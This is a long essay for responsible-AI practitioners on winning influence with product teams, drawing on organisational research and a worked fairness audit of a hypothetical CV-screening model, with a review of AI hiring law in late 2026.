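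This is probably because people interpret a disagreement based on what they already think of each other. In a Yale Daily News report on this research, DiBenigno says the two groups had spent more than a decade "stereotyping and looking down on the other group". If a commander's first dealing with a clinician is a recommendation that interferes with the commander's orders, it confirms those stereotypes. A commander who has already met the clinician and seen that they understand the unit's work may take the same recommendation seriously.

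Getting to know people this way takes time. Clinicians with heavy caseloads and no time for liaison mostly failed to gain influence over commanders, according to Yale Daily News. DiBenigno suggested giving new clinicians time to introduce themselves, so that the first meeting isn't about a dispute. A responsible-AI team that spends all its time on reviews may likewise do each review well but see few of its recommendations followed.

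Responsible-AI practitioners have one advantage over the clinicians because they can often guess when conflict will come, usually in the last weeks before a launch. A practitioner with the launch calendar can meet a team two or three months earlier, when she has nothing to ask for.

DiBenigno also found that, depending on personal characteristics such as gender, some clinicians had fewer tactics available or had to use slower and more tiring ones to reach the same level of influence as others. This put them at greater risk of running out of time. A manager who assesses practitioners by how quickly product teams warm to them will partly be measuring such disadvantages.

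The study developed a theory from the 56 histories and didn't test it on new cases. Some commanders may also have been more open to mental health care from the start, which would make relationships with them quicker to form and more productive. Even so, meeting people before any disagreement arises takes so little effort that stronger evidence is hardly needed to justify it.

### Authority from menial work

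The laboratory research is mostly about what happens in the months and years after an introduction. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) followed two groups of safety specialists at a large American research university. Biosafety officers oversaw biological materials such as viruses and toxins, and health physicists oversaw radioactive ones. The groups had similar qualifications and legal duties, and 71 laboratories used both kinds of material, so the same researchers dealt with both groups. Huising shadowed the specialists five days a week for four months and then kept returning for 22 months.

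The groups kept different tasks for themselves. The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They reviewed research plans, ran training and inspected each lab once a year, but left waste and spills to contractors, lab technicians and the facilities department. The health physicists did the expert work too, but they also collected waste, delivered supplies, tested floors and sinks for contamination and cleaned up spills, which took them into each lab two or three times a month. Huising calls such chores "scut work", a hospital term for low-skilled and often dirty tasks that experts usually hand to someone else. The groups' founders had chosen these arrangements decades earlier, and the university had been willing to pay for both.

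For a long time, the choice made no visible difference. Then a government inspection led the university to create a new management system that let researchers bring complaints to managers. During Huising's fieldwork, researchers raised seven complaints about the health physicists' rules and advice, and none went beyond the lab. They raised 13 about the biosafety officers, and 11 of those reached managers, who made the officers write down their procedures, change several of them and hand much of the oversight to academic departments. Managers also asked the health physicists to take over the biosafety officers' job of disposing of contaminated needles and broken glass. The health physicists agreed in exchange for more money and staff.

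Huising argues that menial work gave the health physicists "relational authority", the ability to get people to comply voluntarily. Some of this authority came from favours. At a meeting about moving several labs, academics and administrators spent 70 minutes learning that they would have to hire outside experts to move their chemical and biological materials. A health physicist then took about five minutes to offer to survey, pack and move the radioactive materials himself, provided that the labs stopped using them two days beforehand. A faculty member who thanked him afterwards became much more welcoming when he visited the lab. The health physicists also lent their own lab to a demanding professor during building work and moved his equipment. In return, he gave them what one health physicist called "invaluable pieces of information" about people and departments.

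The health physicists also corrected mistakes privately and on the spot. One found a contaminated needle in the wrong bin, and the researcher responsible complained that the training had been confusing. He listened, admitted that she might have a point and had the lab retrained within a week. He also made her fish out the needles and dispose of them properly. The biosafety officers handled a similar problem by issuing formal reprimands at annual inspections, which angered researchers who were truly confused about the rules.

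A rule about doors shows how much the health physicists' regular visits mattered. Both they and the biosafety officers required researchers to keep lab doors closed, which researchers hated because they were always going in and out with their hands full. The health physicists heard the complaints in person. One of them smiled, agreed that the rule was a nuisance, said it still applied, and looked in again over the next two days. The biosafety officers were seldom there and didn't know that people were unhappy. Researchers complained to managers instead, who learned that no regulation specifically required the officers' rule, and the university dropped it.

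Safety staff also learned from visiting labs often. A health physicist with 40 years at the university could sense when people in a lab were tense because they were close to a big result, and he visited more often then because that was when they made mistakes. The biosafety officers read the labs' published papers and knew the science well. But when a student asked one of them how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, she gave the wrong answer, even after several clarifying questions.

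In AI companies, the closest thing to collecting waste is probably work on data. A practitioner who labels test messages by hand or reads through appeals does work that the team needs and nobody wants to do. She also learns how the data goes wrong, which she would not find out from the model's documentation.

The health physicists gave up status to gain authority. They dressed for dirty work, and some researchers called them a nuisance or worse. Because students and junior researchers came and went, there were always newcomers who did not yet respect them.

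Responsible-AI practitioners also start from a weaker position than the two safety groups, which both had formal authority. Labs needed a licence to use the materials, and the specialists oversaw the licensing. Menial work helped the health physicists use that authority, but the study can't show that it would make up for not having any. The study also examined complaints and who controlled the work. Before the new management system, the university's records showed no difference between the groups in accidents or failures, so there is no evidence that the better-liked specialists made the labs safer.

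### Sharing knowledge or guarding it

Helpfulness has led to worse results elsewhere. In *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?*, Radaelli, Currie and Mantere studied quality managers in 12 Italian hospitals who were helping senior doctors design integrated care pathways, which organise a patient's treatment across several departments. The doctors needed the help because they were often reluctant to work with other departments, but they didn't want people without medical training deciding how to treat patients.

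*Advice to organizational professionals*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes how some quality managers lost out by being too generous. Doctors were keen to learn Lean methods, a set of techniques for finding and removing waste in a process. Managers who naively taught them everything risked becoming unnecessary, because the doctors could then do the work alone and push them aside. Others tried to impress by making grand promises or taking on menial tasks, such as organising and transcribing meetings. This got them into important clinical meetings, but the doctors often treated them as subordinates.

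Radaelli and colleagues compared the tactics that managers used and identified two routes to lasting influence. In both, managers first got to know executives and senior doctors well enough to learn about hospital strategy and clinical practice. They combined this with their own expertise in running a process, which gave them a mix of knowledge that the executives and doctors wanted but couldn't reproduce.

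They then used it in opposite ways. Managers on the "selfless" route openly shared what they knew and used it to help departments and executives work together. The hospital came to value them for connecting its parts and asked them to do the same elsewhere, for example in clinical safety. Managers on the "selfish" route kept their methods opaque and offered their services as internal consultants. They gained a secure niche in integrated care and a good deal of independence within it.

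Whether sharing expertise is naive or successful seems to depend on whether the person sharing it still has knowledge that others need. A doctor who has learned a Lean technique no longer needs the person who taught it, but a doctor who got good advice on how to get cardiology and rehabilitation to cooperate will need more next month, because the advice depended on knowing both departments. Similarly, a fairness practitioner can give a product team her test script and still be useful if she also knows what happened when four other teams used it.

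Guarding knowledge suits fairness work less well. Engineers are unlikely to trust an error rate if they can't see how the practitioner calculated it, and a test that only she can run will stop when she leaves. She could become indispensable while the company remains unable to check its own products. A practitioner who expects layoffs may still be tempted by this selfish approach, and wanting to keep her job isn't unreasonable. But the study's outcome is the quality managers' influence and standing, which don't necessarily benefit patients.

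The Italian findings on menial work seem to contradict Huising's, possibly because the work itself was different. The health physicists did their chores at the lab bench and dealt with the hazard they were experts in, so every waste collection taught them something about safety. They also continued to do expert work, and everyone knew they could enforce rules. Taking minutes gets a quality manager into the room, but it doesn't use their expertise, and others may come to see them as the person who takes minutes. This explanation fits both studies, though neither tested it. If it is right, a responsible-AI practitioner would do better to label the team's test data than to organise its meetings.

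### Spending goodwill on disagreement

A good reputation isn't much use to a practitioner who never says anything unwelcome. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, the social psychologist Edwin Hollander (1958) proposed a way that reputation and dissent fit together. He began with the puzzle that psychologists tended to describe leaders both as people who uphold their group's norms and as people with enough status to change them.

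Hollander argued that a member first builds up "idiosyncrasy credit", a stock of favourable impressions in other people's minds, by contributing to the group and meeting its expectations. The member can later draw on this credit to depart from the group's norms without losing standing. The group may reject a newcomer who does the same thing, because the newcomer has no credit to draw on.

On this view, the hypothetical practitioner who read 300 appeals has earned enough credit to tell the fraud team that its model treats some users worse, and perhaps that it should delay an update. If she had said so at the first meeting, the team might have concluded that she didn't understand its work. Her credit depends on particular people, so she can lose it in a reorganisation through no fault of her own.

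The army and laboratory studies fit this idea but didn't test it, since neither measured how much goodwill anyone had or how much a given disagreement reduced it. DiBenigno's clinicians had to establish themselves before conflicts used up the little standing they had. Huising writes that favours gave the health physicists "a form of credit" that offset researchers' small complaints about their rules.

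A good objection can add to a practitioner's credibility, so the comparison with money can also mislead by suggesting that every objection uses some of it up. The health physicist who made a researcher retrieve the needles also got her lab the training it wanted, and probably improved his reputation. A fraud team that avoids a scandal because of the practitioner's warning has reason to listen to her next time.

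Some problems can't wait until she has built up enough credibility. If the fraud model is cutting people off from their income this week, she would be wrong to spend three months making herself useful first. She can ask someone the team already trusts to raise the problem with her, as John, the hospital doctor in Battilana and Casciaro's research, relied on Carol's standing with his colleagues. If she has no such ally, she may have to raise it anyway and accept that the relationship will start badly.

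### Becoming too accommodating

A practitioner who depends on being liked may stop raising problems that would make her unpopular, even if she isn't cynical. She drops one recommendation because the team is tired and softens another because the manager has been kind to her. After a year, she has an excellent reputation but has changed very little.

Ahlawat and colleagues found that AI ethics staff made compromises or narrowed their requests in advance because they expected product teams to object. Because product teams usually come to ethics staff late, one interviewee concentrated on fixes the teams could still apply and spent less time recommending harder ones, such as collecting new data. This is a sensible use of time on any single product, but if a practitioner does it every time, product teams may never hear that they need new data, so they never have to refuse to collect it.

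The health physicists are a partial counterexample. They were friendly, but they rarely bent the rules. The one who offered to move the labs' materials would do it only if the labs went two days without radioactive work. The one who sympathised about doors still made people close them. People can evidently do favours and still hold firm on the main point, although it must be easier with a licensing system behind them.

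The health physicists' methods would create another problem in a fairness review. One of them described the benefits of fixing things quietly: "there is no record, no one outside the laboratory knows about the problem". This protected the researchers' pride and the specialists' independence, and it also meant that managers never examined the health physicists' door rule as they did the biosafety officers'. If a fairness practitioner worked this way, five teams could each fix the same fault without anyone noticing that it came from a dataset they all shared. She can correct people in private and still keep a written record of what she found.

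Researchers who worked in the labs were among those the safety rules protected, and they could complain to the specialists in person. But the users whom the fraud model wrongly suspends never meet the practitioner, so she can learn little from a product team's gratitude about whether she is serving those users.

The best reply to the objection is an earlier study by DiBenigno, which compared ways of organising the same job. Yale Daily News describes it as a 30-month field study of four army combat brigades. Some clinicians worked in a clinic and saw soldiers from any unit. They never got to know particular commanders, and the two sides continued to stereotype each other. Other clinicians were fully embedded in a brigade. They knew its commanders well but were at high risk of losing sight of their own goal, the soldiers' mental health, because they had no colleagues nearby who shared it. In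 *Warriors versus experts*, a doctoral thesis on the same subject, DiBenigno (2016) refers to a "dark side of personalization without anchoring".

A third arrangement avoided both problems. Each clinician was the contact for a specific set of commanders but still worked in a clinic with other clinicians, which DiBenigno calls "anchored personalization". MetroMBA, a business-school news site, reports that commanders followed clinicians' recommendations 90% of the time in clinics organised this way. MIT Sloan's *Can organizational change help the Army address PTSD?* describes the improvement as dramatic. So keeping some distance from commanders didn't reduce the clinicians' influence. They had personal relationships with commanders, but they also went back to colleagues who would ask how the patient was.

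DiBenigno acknowledged that clinicians who see only soldiers from their own units can't fill gaps in their schedules with other patients or cover for absent colleagues. This inflexibility is a more serious problem for a responsible-AI team of three than for an army clinic. The study also doesn't show how such a team would fare with product managers who, unlike the commanders, may be able to avoid it altogether.

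Still, the idea is easy to copy on a small scale. A central team can give each product group a named contact, as some already do, and have a second practitioner read every set of recommendations before it goes out. The second reader has no friendship with the product manager to protect and can ask why a serious finding was softened into a suggestion. A practitioner who works alone would have to look elsewhere for someone to notice when she is being too lenient, and the network of fellow advocates is a good place to look.

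## Preparing evidence and tools before a team asks

Even practitioners whom product teams like and trust often get little notice of a launch. One product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that the manager's team tried to track other teams' release dates, but that some were secret. A practitioner who hears about a launch three weeks beforehand has no time to invent a fairness test, find data for it and work out the trade-offs of each remedy. If she did most of that in a quiet month, she can spend the three weeks on the product itself.

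### When teams are open to change

Companies seem to change their working habits in bursts. Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, studied how three manufacturing and service organisations adapted new technology after introducing it. Users explored and modified the technology for a fairly brief period at the start, then settled into a routine. Earlier research had often assumed that people improve a new process steadily as they gain experience. *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, a companion article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that effort and attention fell dramatically after the first few months. Later, an unresolved problem or a new challenge often set off another burst.

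Suppose the hypothetical chat company replaces the software it uses to test its models. In the first weeks, engineers are still deciding what the test report should include, so asking them to add a column for error rates by accent is a small request. A year later, several teams have built their routines around the report, so adding the column would mean revisiting a settled decision.

The comparison is loose because AI teams keep changing their products long after launch. An engineer interviewed for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) described a constant loop of validating, testing and improving the model. But a team can revise its model every week and still judge it by the same few numbers, so the chance to change what it measures may come only at certain times, even if the model can be changed at any time.

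A crisis can also give practitioners temporary power to start work that continues after the crisis ends. Practitioners told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had more control than usual when a problem threatened the company's reputation, and some could "be more heavy-handed in how we fix the model". One engineer developed a way to tell different types of sensitive content apart during periods such as elections and public unrest, which led to a broader project on sensitive content.

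If nobody has prepared evidence or tools, the company will probably choose a quick patch. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. An applied scientist thought that product teams would choose such "band-aid solutions" nine times out of ten if responsible-AI staff weren't involved. Crises caused by known faults are the easiest to prepare for. Staff already knew about some of the faults in generative AI products that made the news after release, but hadn't prioritized them.

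### How engineers fit fairness into their work

Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems at seven large technology companies. These systems choose the posts, products or jobs that a person sees. The sample is small and the interviews date from 2022, but they provide the engineers' perspective, which is mostly missing from research on responsible-AI practitioners.

The engineers began thinking about fairness while collecting data. The legal team told them which personal attributes they couldn't use, and the engineers guessed where the data might be unfair and wrote metrics to check. They then tested the model on stored data and searched by hand for surprising results. The fairness team typically joined only after the model was running with real users. Recommender systems are hard to test before that point because the results depend on how people respond to the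 recommendations.

All 11 engineers spent 10% or less of their time on fairness, although they all said they cared about it and their job required it. Most could choose whether to act on the fairness team's feedback. One engineer said that if the feedback was about removing one feature (a piece of information the model uses), "normally we will simply do it". Anything that took a lot of work needed a broader discussion. Yan and colleagues warn that engineers may solve the easy problems this way and neglect more serious ones.

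Joining late also made the fairness team's advice worse. Its members asked about abbreviations that the project's documents explained, and sometimes commented on designs that the engineers had since changed. When told that part of a model might introduce bias, one engineer wanted to know the reasoning. The engineers found legal teams much easier to work with because those teams got involved early, gave clear guidelines, and, when they refused something, gave what one engineer called "a clear 'no'."

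Fairness teams can't fully copy this, because few fairness questions have such a definite answer. But a practitioner can write down what she always asks for and why, and read the current design before commenting on it.

### How risk managers gained influence through tools

Product teams can use written guidance and ready-made tests when the practitioner isn't in the room. The best evidence on whether such tools bring influence comes from banking. In *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?*, Hall, Mikes and Millo (2015) followed risk managers at two UK banks for five years, studying how these specialists built connections with decision-makers and how they did "toolmaking", meaning adopting, using and reworking tools. Earlier research had explained experts' influence mainly by their formal position and personal connections, but Hall and colleagues argue that toolmaking is also central to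 how experts compete for managers' attention.

*How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compares the risk groups at two banks, which it calls Saxon and Anglo. The groups had the same influence in theory, but in practice Saxon's took part in critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its specialism. Saxon's risk managers kept looking for important problems they could help with and developed tools, such as quarterly risk reports, that spread their expertise. They controlled the design of these tools but included business managers' ideas, and made sure everyone could understand the results. Anglo's risk managers were good at only some of these things.

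*Do they look to you?* (2013), a blog post on the same skills, gives two examples. In one, a risk group showed managers early drafts of its templates for planning ahead. The managers discussed the drafts with their senior staff and could see their influence on the final version. In the other, a chief risk officer kept a quarterly report free of jargon, even though it drew on complex risk models, and used the first few pages to show the risks as traffic lights.

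A comparison of two banks can't show that the tools caused the risk managers' influence. Managers may pay more attention to a report because it comes from a group that already matters to them. Regulators also expect banks to manage risk, which gives risk managers an advantage over most fairness practitioners.

Still, Saxon's approach of keeping control while taking advice would suit a fairness test. A recruitment manager could decide which stages of hiring the report covers and how it looks. The practitioner would decide which groups it compares, because nobody should trust the report if the manager could leave out a group with an embarrassing result.

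### Listing the models and ranking the risks

A practitioner can start preparing with the same list of models she uses to find out whom to contact. She can compile a first version from launch documents and a short survey of model owners, adding each model's inputs and outputs so she knows what she could test. Such lists soon go out of date, so some of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were building software to update them automatically. A practitioner working alone could recheck the ten most worrying models every three months.

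She then ranks the models by risk so she knows where to prepare first. One interviewee's team wanted a method that was "efficient, replicable, and at the same time contextual". In practice, this might mean asking the same few questions about every model and answering them based on how people use it. How badly could a mistake hurt someone? How many people does the model affect? Would they notice a mistake, and could they appeal? Is there reason to suspect it works worse for some groups?

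For the hypothetical chat company, the result might look like this:

| Model | Owner | People affected | What a mistake can do | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspension | Fraud team | 30,000 suspended accounts a year | Cut someone off from their income | 1 |
| CV screening | Recruitment software team | 1,400 applicants in the last hiring round | Reject a good candidate, who never learns why | 2 |
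| Transcription | Voice team | Everyone who receives a voice message | Garble a message | 3 |
| Sticker recommendations | Chat team | 40 million users | Show an unsuitable sticker | 4 |

Someone else might reasonably swap the first two. The order only has to be good enough for the practitioner to see that she should prepare a test for CV screening before she considers stickers.

### Testing a metric in advance

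The ethics teams in Ahlawat and colleagues' study usually developed a new metric with one product team. Once it proved useful, they packaged it for other teams and helped them apply it, and some ethics teams eventually built it into company-wide systems. When time was short, they often extended a product team's existing measurements, and one interviewee said that "sometimes it's better to just build on what teams already have".

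A practitioner can test a metric before any team needs it. She could run it on old data, ask a colleague to repeat the calculation, and create artificial data with a known gap to see whether the metric detects it. A mistake at this stage takes her an afternoon to fix, without the risk of losing the product team's trust.

The results also have to be easy to read. One engineer redesigned a fairness tool to show some results as bar charts and others as exact percentages. Another worked at a global company with hundreds of possible user groups, too many to compare at a glance. The team there considered summaries, such as how much performance varied between groups and which groups were outliers. Such summaries help engineers spot a problem, but engineers also need the detailed results to find out who is affected.

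One social media company's ethics team lacked usable demographic data, so it devised a simple metric of how much individual users' experiences differed. The team expected that reducing the overall difference would also reduce differences between demographic groups. This seems plausible, but it could fail if most of the improvement went to people outside the worst-off group.

Other people also need to know how to use the metric. Half of the engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed had trouble reusing their company's old fairness metrics. One could find the code and comments but couldn't tell whether the metric suited a new project. The engineers typically wrote more than five new metrics for each system. A short note with the code could save some of this work if it explains what question the metric is meant to answer, what data it needs and where it has failed. Listing the failures matters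 because engineers can choose a metric that is convenient but unsuitable. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research in which engineers adapted their systems to fit the metrics in a fairness toolkit, even when those metrics didn't apply.

### A worked example: screening CVs

The chat company's CV-screening model decides which applications a recruiter will read. Nobody has asked for a fairness review, but the practitioner ranked the model second, so she tests it on the last hiring round after speaking to the legal department. Yan and colleagues note that some companies avoid measuring unfairness because they fear that a bad result could add to their legal liability. A hiring model is an obvious place for that fear to arise.

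In this hypothetical round, the model passed 300 of 1,000 male applicants (group A) and 84 of 400 female applicants (group B).

The pass rates are 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30% for men and 84 ÷ 400 = 21% for women. The gap is 9 percentage points, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 21 ÷ 30 = 0.70.

An engineer will want to know whether the gap could be due to chance. The gap's standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary between similar sets of applicants, is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 ÷ 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 4 to 14 points. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though the true gap could be much smaller or larger than 9 points.

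For the ratio to reach 0.80, the women's pass rate would have to be 0.80 × 30% = 24%. At that rate, 96 of the 400 women would pass, 12 more than the model passed. At equal pass rates, 120 women would pass, 36 more than the model passed.

### What the four-fifths rule can tell you

The 0.80 figure comes from the four-fifths rule, part of the hiring guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The rule divides the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group by the highest group's rate. The agencies generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a hiring practice puts the group at a disadvantage.

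A low ratio doesn't by itself make the practice illegal, because an employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. A ratio above 0.80 doesn't guarantee safety either, because smaller differences can count under the guidelines if they are both statistically and practically significant. In April 2025, a presidential order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that have unequal effects without proven intent to discriminate. The order didn't repeal the statute under which applicants can sue. A practitioner should ask a lawyer about the current position before relying on the rule.

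The practitioner's result is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.87, so she can be fairly confident that the model passes women at a lower rate, but not that the true ratio is below 0.80.

Even a precise ratio wouldn't show whether the model is fair. The company could satisfy the rule by rejecting 38 more men, which wouldn't help any women. A model that passed 95% of men and 77% of women would also satisfy it, with a ratio of 0.81, but its 18-point gap would be twice the one in the example.

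The biggest problem is that the rule doesn't account for who was qualified. Suppose recruiters read all 1,400 CVs and judge 400 of the men to be qualified, of whom the model passed 280, or 70%. If they judge 112 women to be qualified and the model passed 78 of them, it also passed 70% of the qualified women. But if they judge 160 women to be qualified and the model passed 80, it passed only half. With a few unqualified women also passing, both cases fit the same 84 passes and the same ratio of 0.70, but the second is much more worrying. The recruiters may be biased too, so even this comparison isn't conclusive.

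The ratio is still a good reason to investigate. It is quick to calculate and gives engineers a familiar kind of threshold, which fairness work often lacks. But the practitioner shouldn't let the team treat 0.80 as a pass mark.

### Costing the fixes

US law bars employers from using different cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests, so the company can't lower the cut-off only for women until 12 more of them pass. Any fix has to apply to all applicants, and if it also helped more men pass, even more women would need to pass. With 320 men passing, the ratio would reach 0.80 only if 103 women passed, 19 more than before.

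The practitioner asks the engineers and recruiters who would do the work how long each fix would take, and records the latest point at which the team could still use it. In the example, she finds three options. A recruiter could read the 100 highest-scoring applications that the model rejected, at six minutes each, which takes ten hours and can start tomorrow. An engineer could remove a feature that penalises career breaks, which takes two days plus a week of testing. Or two engineers could spend three months retraining the model on new judgements from recruiters.

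She should also note what could go wrong with each change and how to undo it. One engineer in Yan and colleagues' study was reluctant to use techniques from academic research on a live product: "If the model performance drops a lot, it is a disaster."

A list like this makes it easier to agree on something now without giving up on the rest. In the example, the recruiter's ten hours could help this round's applicants while the engineers work on the next round.

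Estimates of time and staff also help practitioners get funding from executives. An advocate interviewed by Duran and colleagues rated their company's responsible-AI work on a "crawl-walk-run" scale, which managers commonly use to show how mature a project is. All 50 rows of the table were red and at the "crawl" stage. The table alone might have done no more than alarm executives, but when they asked for progress to "walk", the advocate could say how long it would take and how many people it would need.

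### Writing a one-page brief

Practitioners often aren't in the meeting where people decide. One advocate told Duran and colleagues that allies find it hard to pass on a message unless they have "a tangible thing", such as a page, a slide deck or a recording, that explains the problem and the proposal. Another found that teams came back with a lot of questions when pointed to general company resources, so spending an afternoon writing a page for that team sometimes made more sense.

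Suppose that a newspaper reports on another company's biased hiring software, and the chat company's head of recruitment asks whether its own model has the same problem. A recruiter who knows the practitioner will be at the meeting that afternoon. The practitioner gives him this page:

> **Our CV-screening model passes fewer women than men.** In the last hiring round, it passed 30% of men (300 of 1,000) and 21% of women (84 of 400). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, which is probably between 4 and 14 percentage points. The women's pass rate is 0.70 of the men's. US hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the model is unfair, and we don't yet know how many of the rejected women were qualified. Recruiters never see the applications the model rejects, so we may be losing good candidates. We recommend approving two steps today. First, a recruiter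 would read the 100 highest-scoring rejected applications, from men and women alike, which would take 10 hours, starting tomorrow. Second, an engineer would remove the career-break feature and retest the model before the next round, which would take two days plus a week of testing. If the gap remains, retraining the model would take two engineers three months. We need a decision from the head of recruitment, and the responsible-AI practitioner can answer questions.

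The recruiter can present this page in two minutes without understanding standard errors. The practitioner can test it by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the analysis to read it and explain it back. If the colleague says that the model breaks the law, or that 12 women deserve jobs, the practitioner needs to rewrite the page. She may want to change the opening for a different listener, but the figures and the uncertainty should stay the same.

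After the next round, she can add the new pass rates. The advocate with the red table liked to show a long-term trend because it described progress, whereas a warning works only if people imagine a harm that didn't happen. But some useful work doesn't produce a number. Another advocate's boss wanted research proposals on sustainability to state how much carbon the research would remove, which the advocate called "an impossible ask". In such cases, she might instead describe what happened to one user and what the team could change.

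## Explaining a fairness problem so that a product team acts

A one-page brief gives a product team the facts, but the team may still see no reason to act. An engineer who doesn't know that speech recognition works worse for some accents needs a different explanation from one who knows this but assumes the practitioner wants to stop the launch. The practitioner has to work out what is keeping this team from acting before she chooses an argument.

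### What holds teams back

Duran and colleagues grouped the obstacles that advocates described into five challenges, and matched each with the strategies that advocates used against it:

| Challenge | What advocates do |
|---|---|
| People don't know about responsible AI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; give real or imagined examples; find an audience and adapt to it |
| People know the principles but don't see how they apply to this product | Show the business value; point to existing policies and practices; appeal to beliefs the team already holds |
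| People see responsible AI or its advocates as a threat to the project | Take a partner's tone; stress shared goals; drop the vocabulary of responsible AI; talk through how the system could go wrong |
| Nobody is sure whether this product has a problem | Ask people with different expertise; put the concern into a short, concrete form |
| Nobody is sure what to do about the problem | Accept gradual improvements; draw on a network of colleagues |

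A strategy that works for one challenge can be useless for another. If the transcription team already accepts that its model transcribes some accents poorly but doesn't know how to fix the problem, it needs a list of possible fixes with estimated costs, and an alarming news story won't help.

Raising awareness is often as simple as speaking up in a meeting. One advocate told teams about an embarrassing incident in the company's past and how the company had dealt with the consequences, so that they could avoid a similar one. Others talked about their own experiences. An advocate who grew up in East Africa found that a personal story could help get a message across, and drew on that background to point out cultural gaps that colleagues had missed.

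The same advocate also described a presentation that went badly early in their career. They had worked with their managers to refine a business case for an executive, arguing that the company should care about responsible AI because its customers did. The executive took this as a claim that the technology was racist, rejected the premise and kept bringing up race. Careful wording evidently can't control how a listener interprets an argument, and some listeners judge the argument by who is making it.

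When a team can't see how the principles apply, an advocate can show that it already follows some of them. One advocate told a product team that its decision not to run AI on confidential emails was a responsible-AI measure because it protected privacy. In the hypothetical chat company, the practitioner could tell the transcription team that testing for accents is much like its existing tests for background noise. Several advocates also drew parallels with security and privacy, which their companies took more seriously.

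A team that sees the practitioner as an opponent needs reassurance before it will listen to evidence. One advocate told a team new to the review process, "I'm not here to block you." This is a good opening if it's true. A practitioner who may have to recommend a delay would do better to promise that the team will hear about any serious problem early, and from her first.

Company policy can settle some arguments, but many advocates avoided invoking it when they had other options. One compared policy to a hammer, which a practitioner can use to hit everything in sight or to tap one nail gently until it holds, leaving someone else to drive it in.

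### Five arguments for fixing the same problem

Most explanations rely on at least one of five arguments. The practitioner could present the fraud model's gap, with 15% of sampled suspensions mistaken for people who write in other languages and 5% for everyone else, in several ways:

| Argument | A hypothetical version for the fraud team | Who is most likely to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Product quality | "Suspensions are three times as likely to be mistaken if the user writes in another language." | Engineers, product managers |
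| Customer demand | "Two large business customers have asked how we prevent wrongful suspensions." | Sales staff, product managers |
| Reputation | "A journalist could find these people in a week." | Executives, press officers |
| Legal compliance | "Our lawyers think this pattern could expose us to a discrimination claim." | Executives, lawyers |
| Moral duty | "We are cutting innocent people off from their income." | People who believe in the company's stated values |

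The product-quality argument presents unfairness as a fault, which engineers are used to fixing. Five of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said they deliberately built a business case to win over product teams. Eight others sincerely believed that ethical AI meant an accurate product or one that worked consistently for every user. The argument is weakest when the affected group is small, as with the transcription model.

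Customer demand is a more immediate reason to act than a general promise of long-term profit. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers showed that they wanted it. But the product often harms someone other than the customer. Recruiters buy CV-screening software, for example, and may be happy with a tool that rejects good applicants. Users may also care more about other issues than fairness. In another study that Deng and colleagues cite, AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public leaned towards safety and privacy.

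Some people in product roles will expect the customer to deal with the problem. In *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of people who work on AI agents, participants who reasoned in a "customer-centric" way often saw AI tools as neutral and placed ethical responsibility on the user. A product manager with this view might fix the fraud model if customers complained, but would see little reason to look for problems customers hadn't noticed.

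Deng and colleagues report that reputation and long-term profit are among the main arguments practitioners use when they ask leaders for money and staff. Several researchers warn, in the same paper, that companies persuaded this way may adopt fairness tools for publicity without dealing with the harm. Reputation is also a poor argument when nobody will discover the harm. Applicants who never learn why a model rejected them can't complain publicly about it, as a suspended shopkeeper might.

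Legal compliance was the strongest argument in Ahlawat and colleagues' interviews. Half of the 26 interviewees set priorities partly by regulatory risk, and seven appealed to product teams by mentioning lawsuits the work could prevent. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Deng and colleagues add that the argument works especially well in companies with established legal and compliance departments. The argument doesn't cover legal harms, and it depends on what the law requires at the time.

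### What the law requires in late 2026

Ahlawat and colleagues held their interviews in 2023, when many companies were preparing for new AI laws. Since then, some of the laws' dates have moved and American policy has changed direction.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

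Suppose the chat company hires in the EU, and the practitioner told the recruitment software team in early 2026 that it had to fix its model by August. A few days before the deadline, the team gained another 16 months. If the date was her only argument, the team could reasonably postpone everything, and it might not believe the next date she gives.

The United States has no general federal law on AI fairness, but older discrimination laws still apply when an employer uses AI. In December 2025, a second presidential order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order didn't repeal any of those laws.

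State and city rules vary widely:

- New York City has enforced a law since July 2023 under which employers can't use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year.
- California's employment regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025.
- Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one.
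- Texas also has a law that took effect in January 2026, but it prohibits only intentional discrimination, and unequal results aren't enough to prove intent.
- Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026. The December 2025 order singled it out for criticism.

A distant deadline is a weak argument for a product team that plans no more than three months ahead. Laws already in effect are more useful because the team has no later start date to wait for. If the company hires in Illinois, for example, the pass rates of 30% for men and 21% for women are a reason to call a lawyer now.

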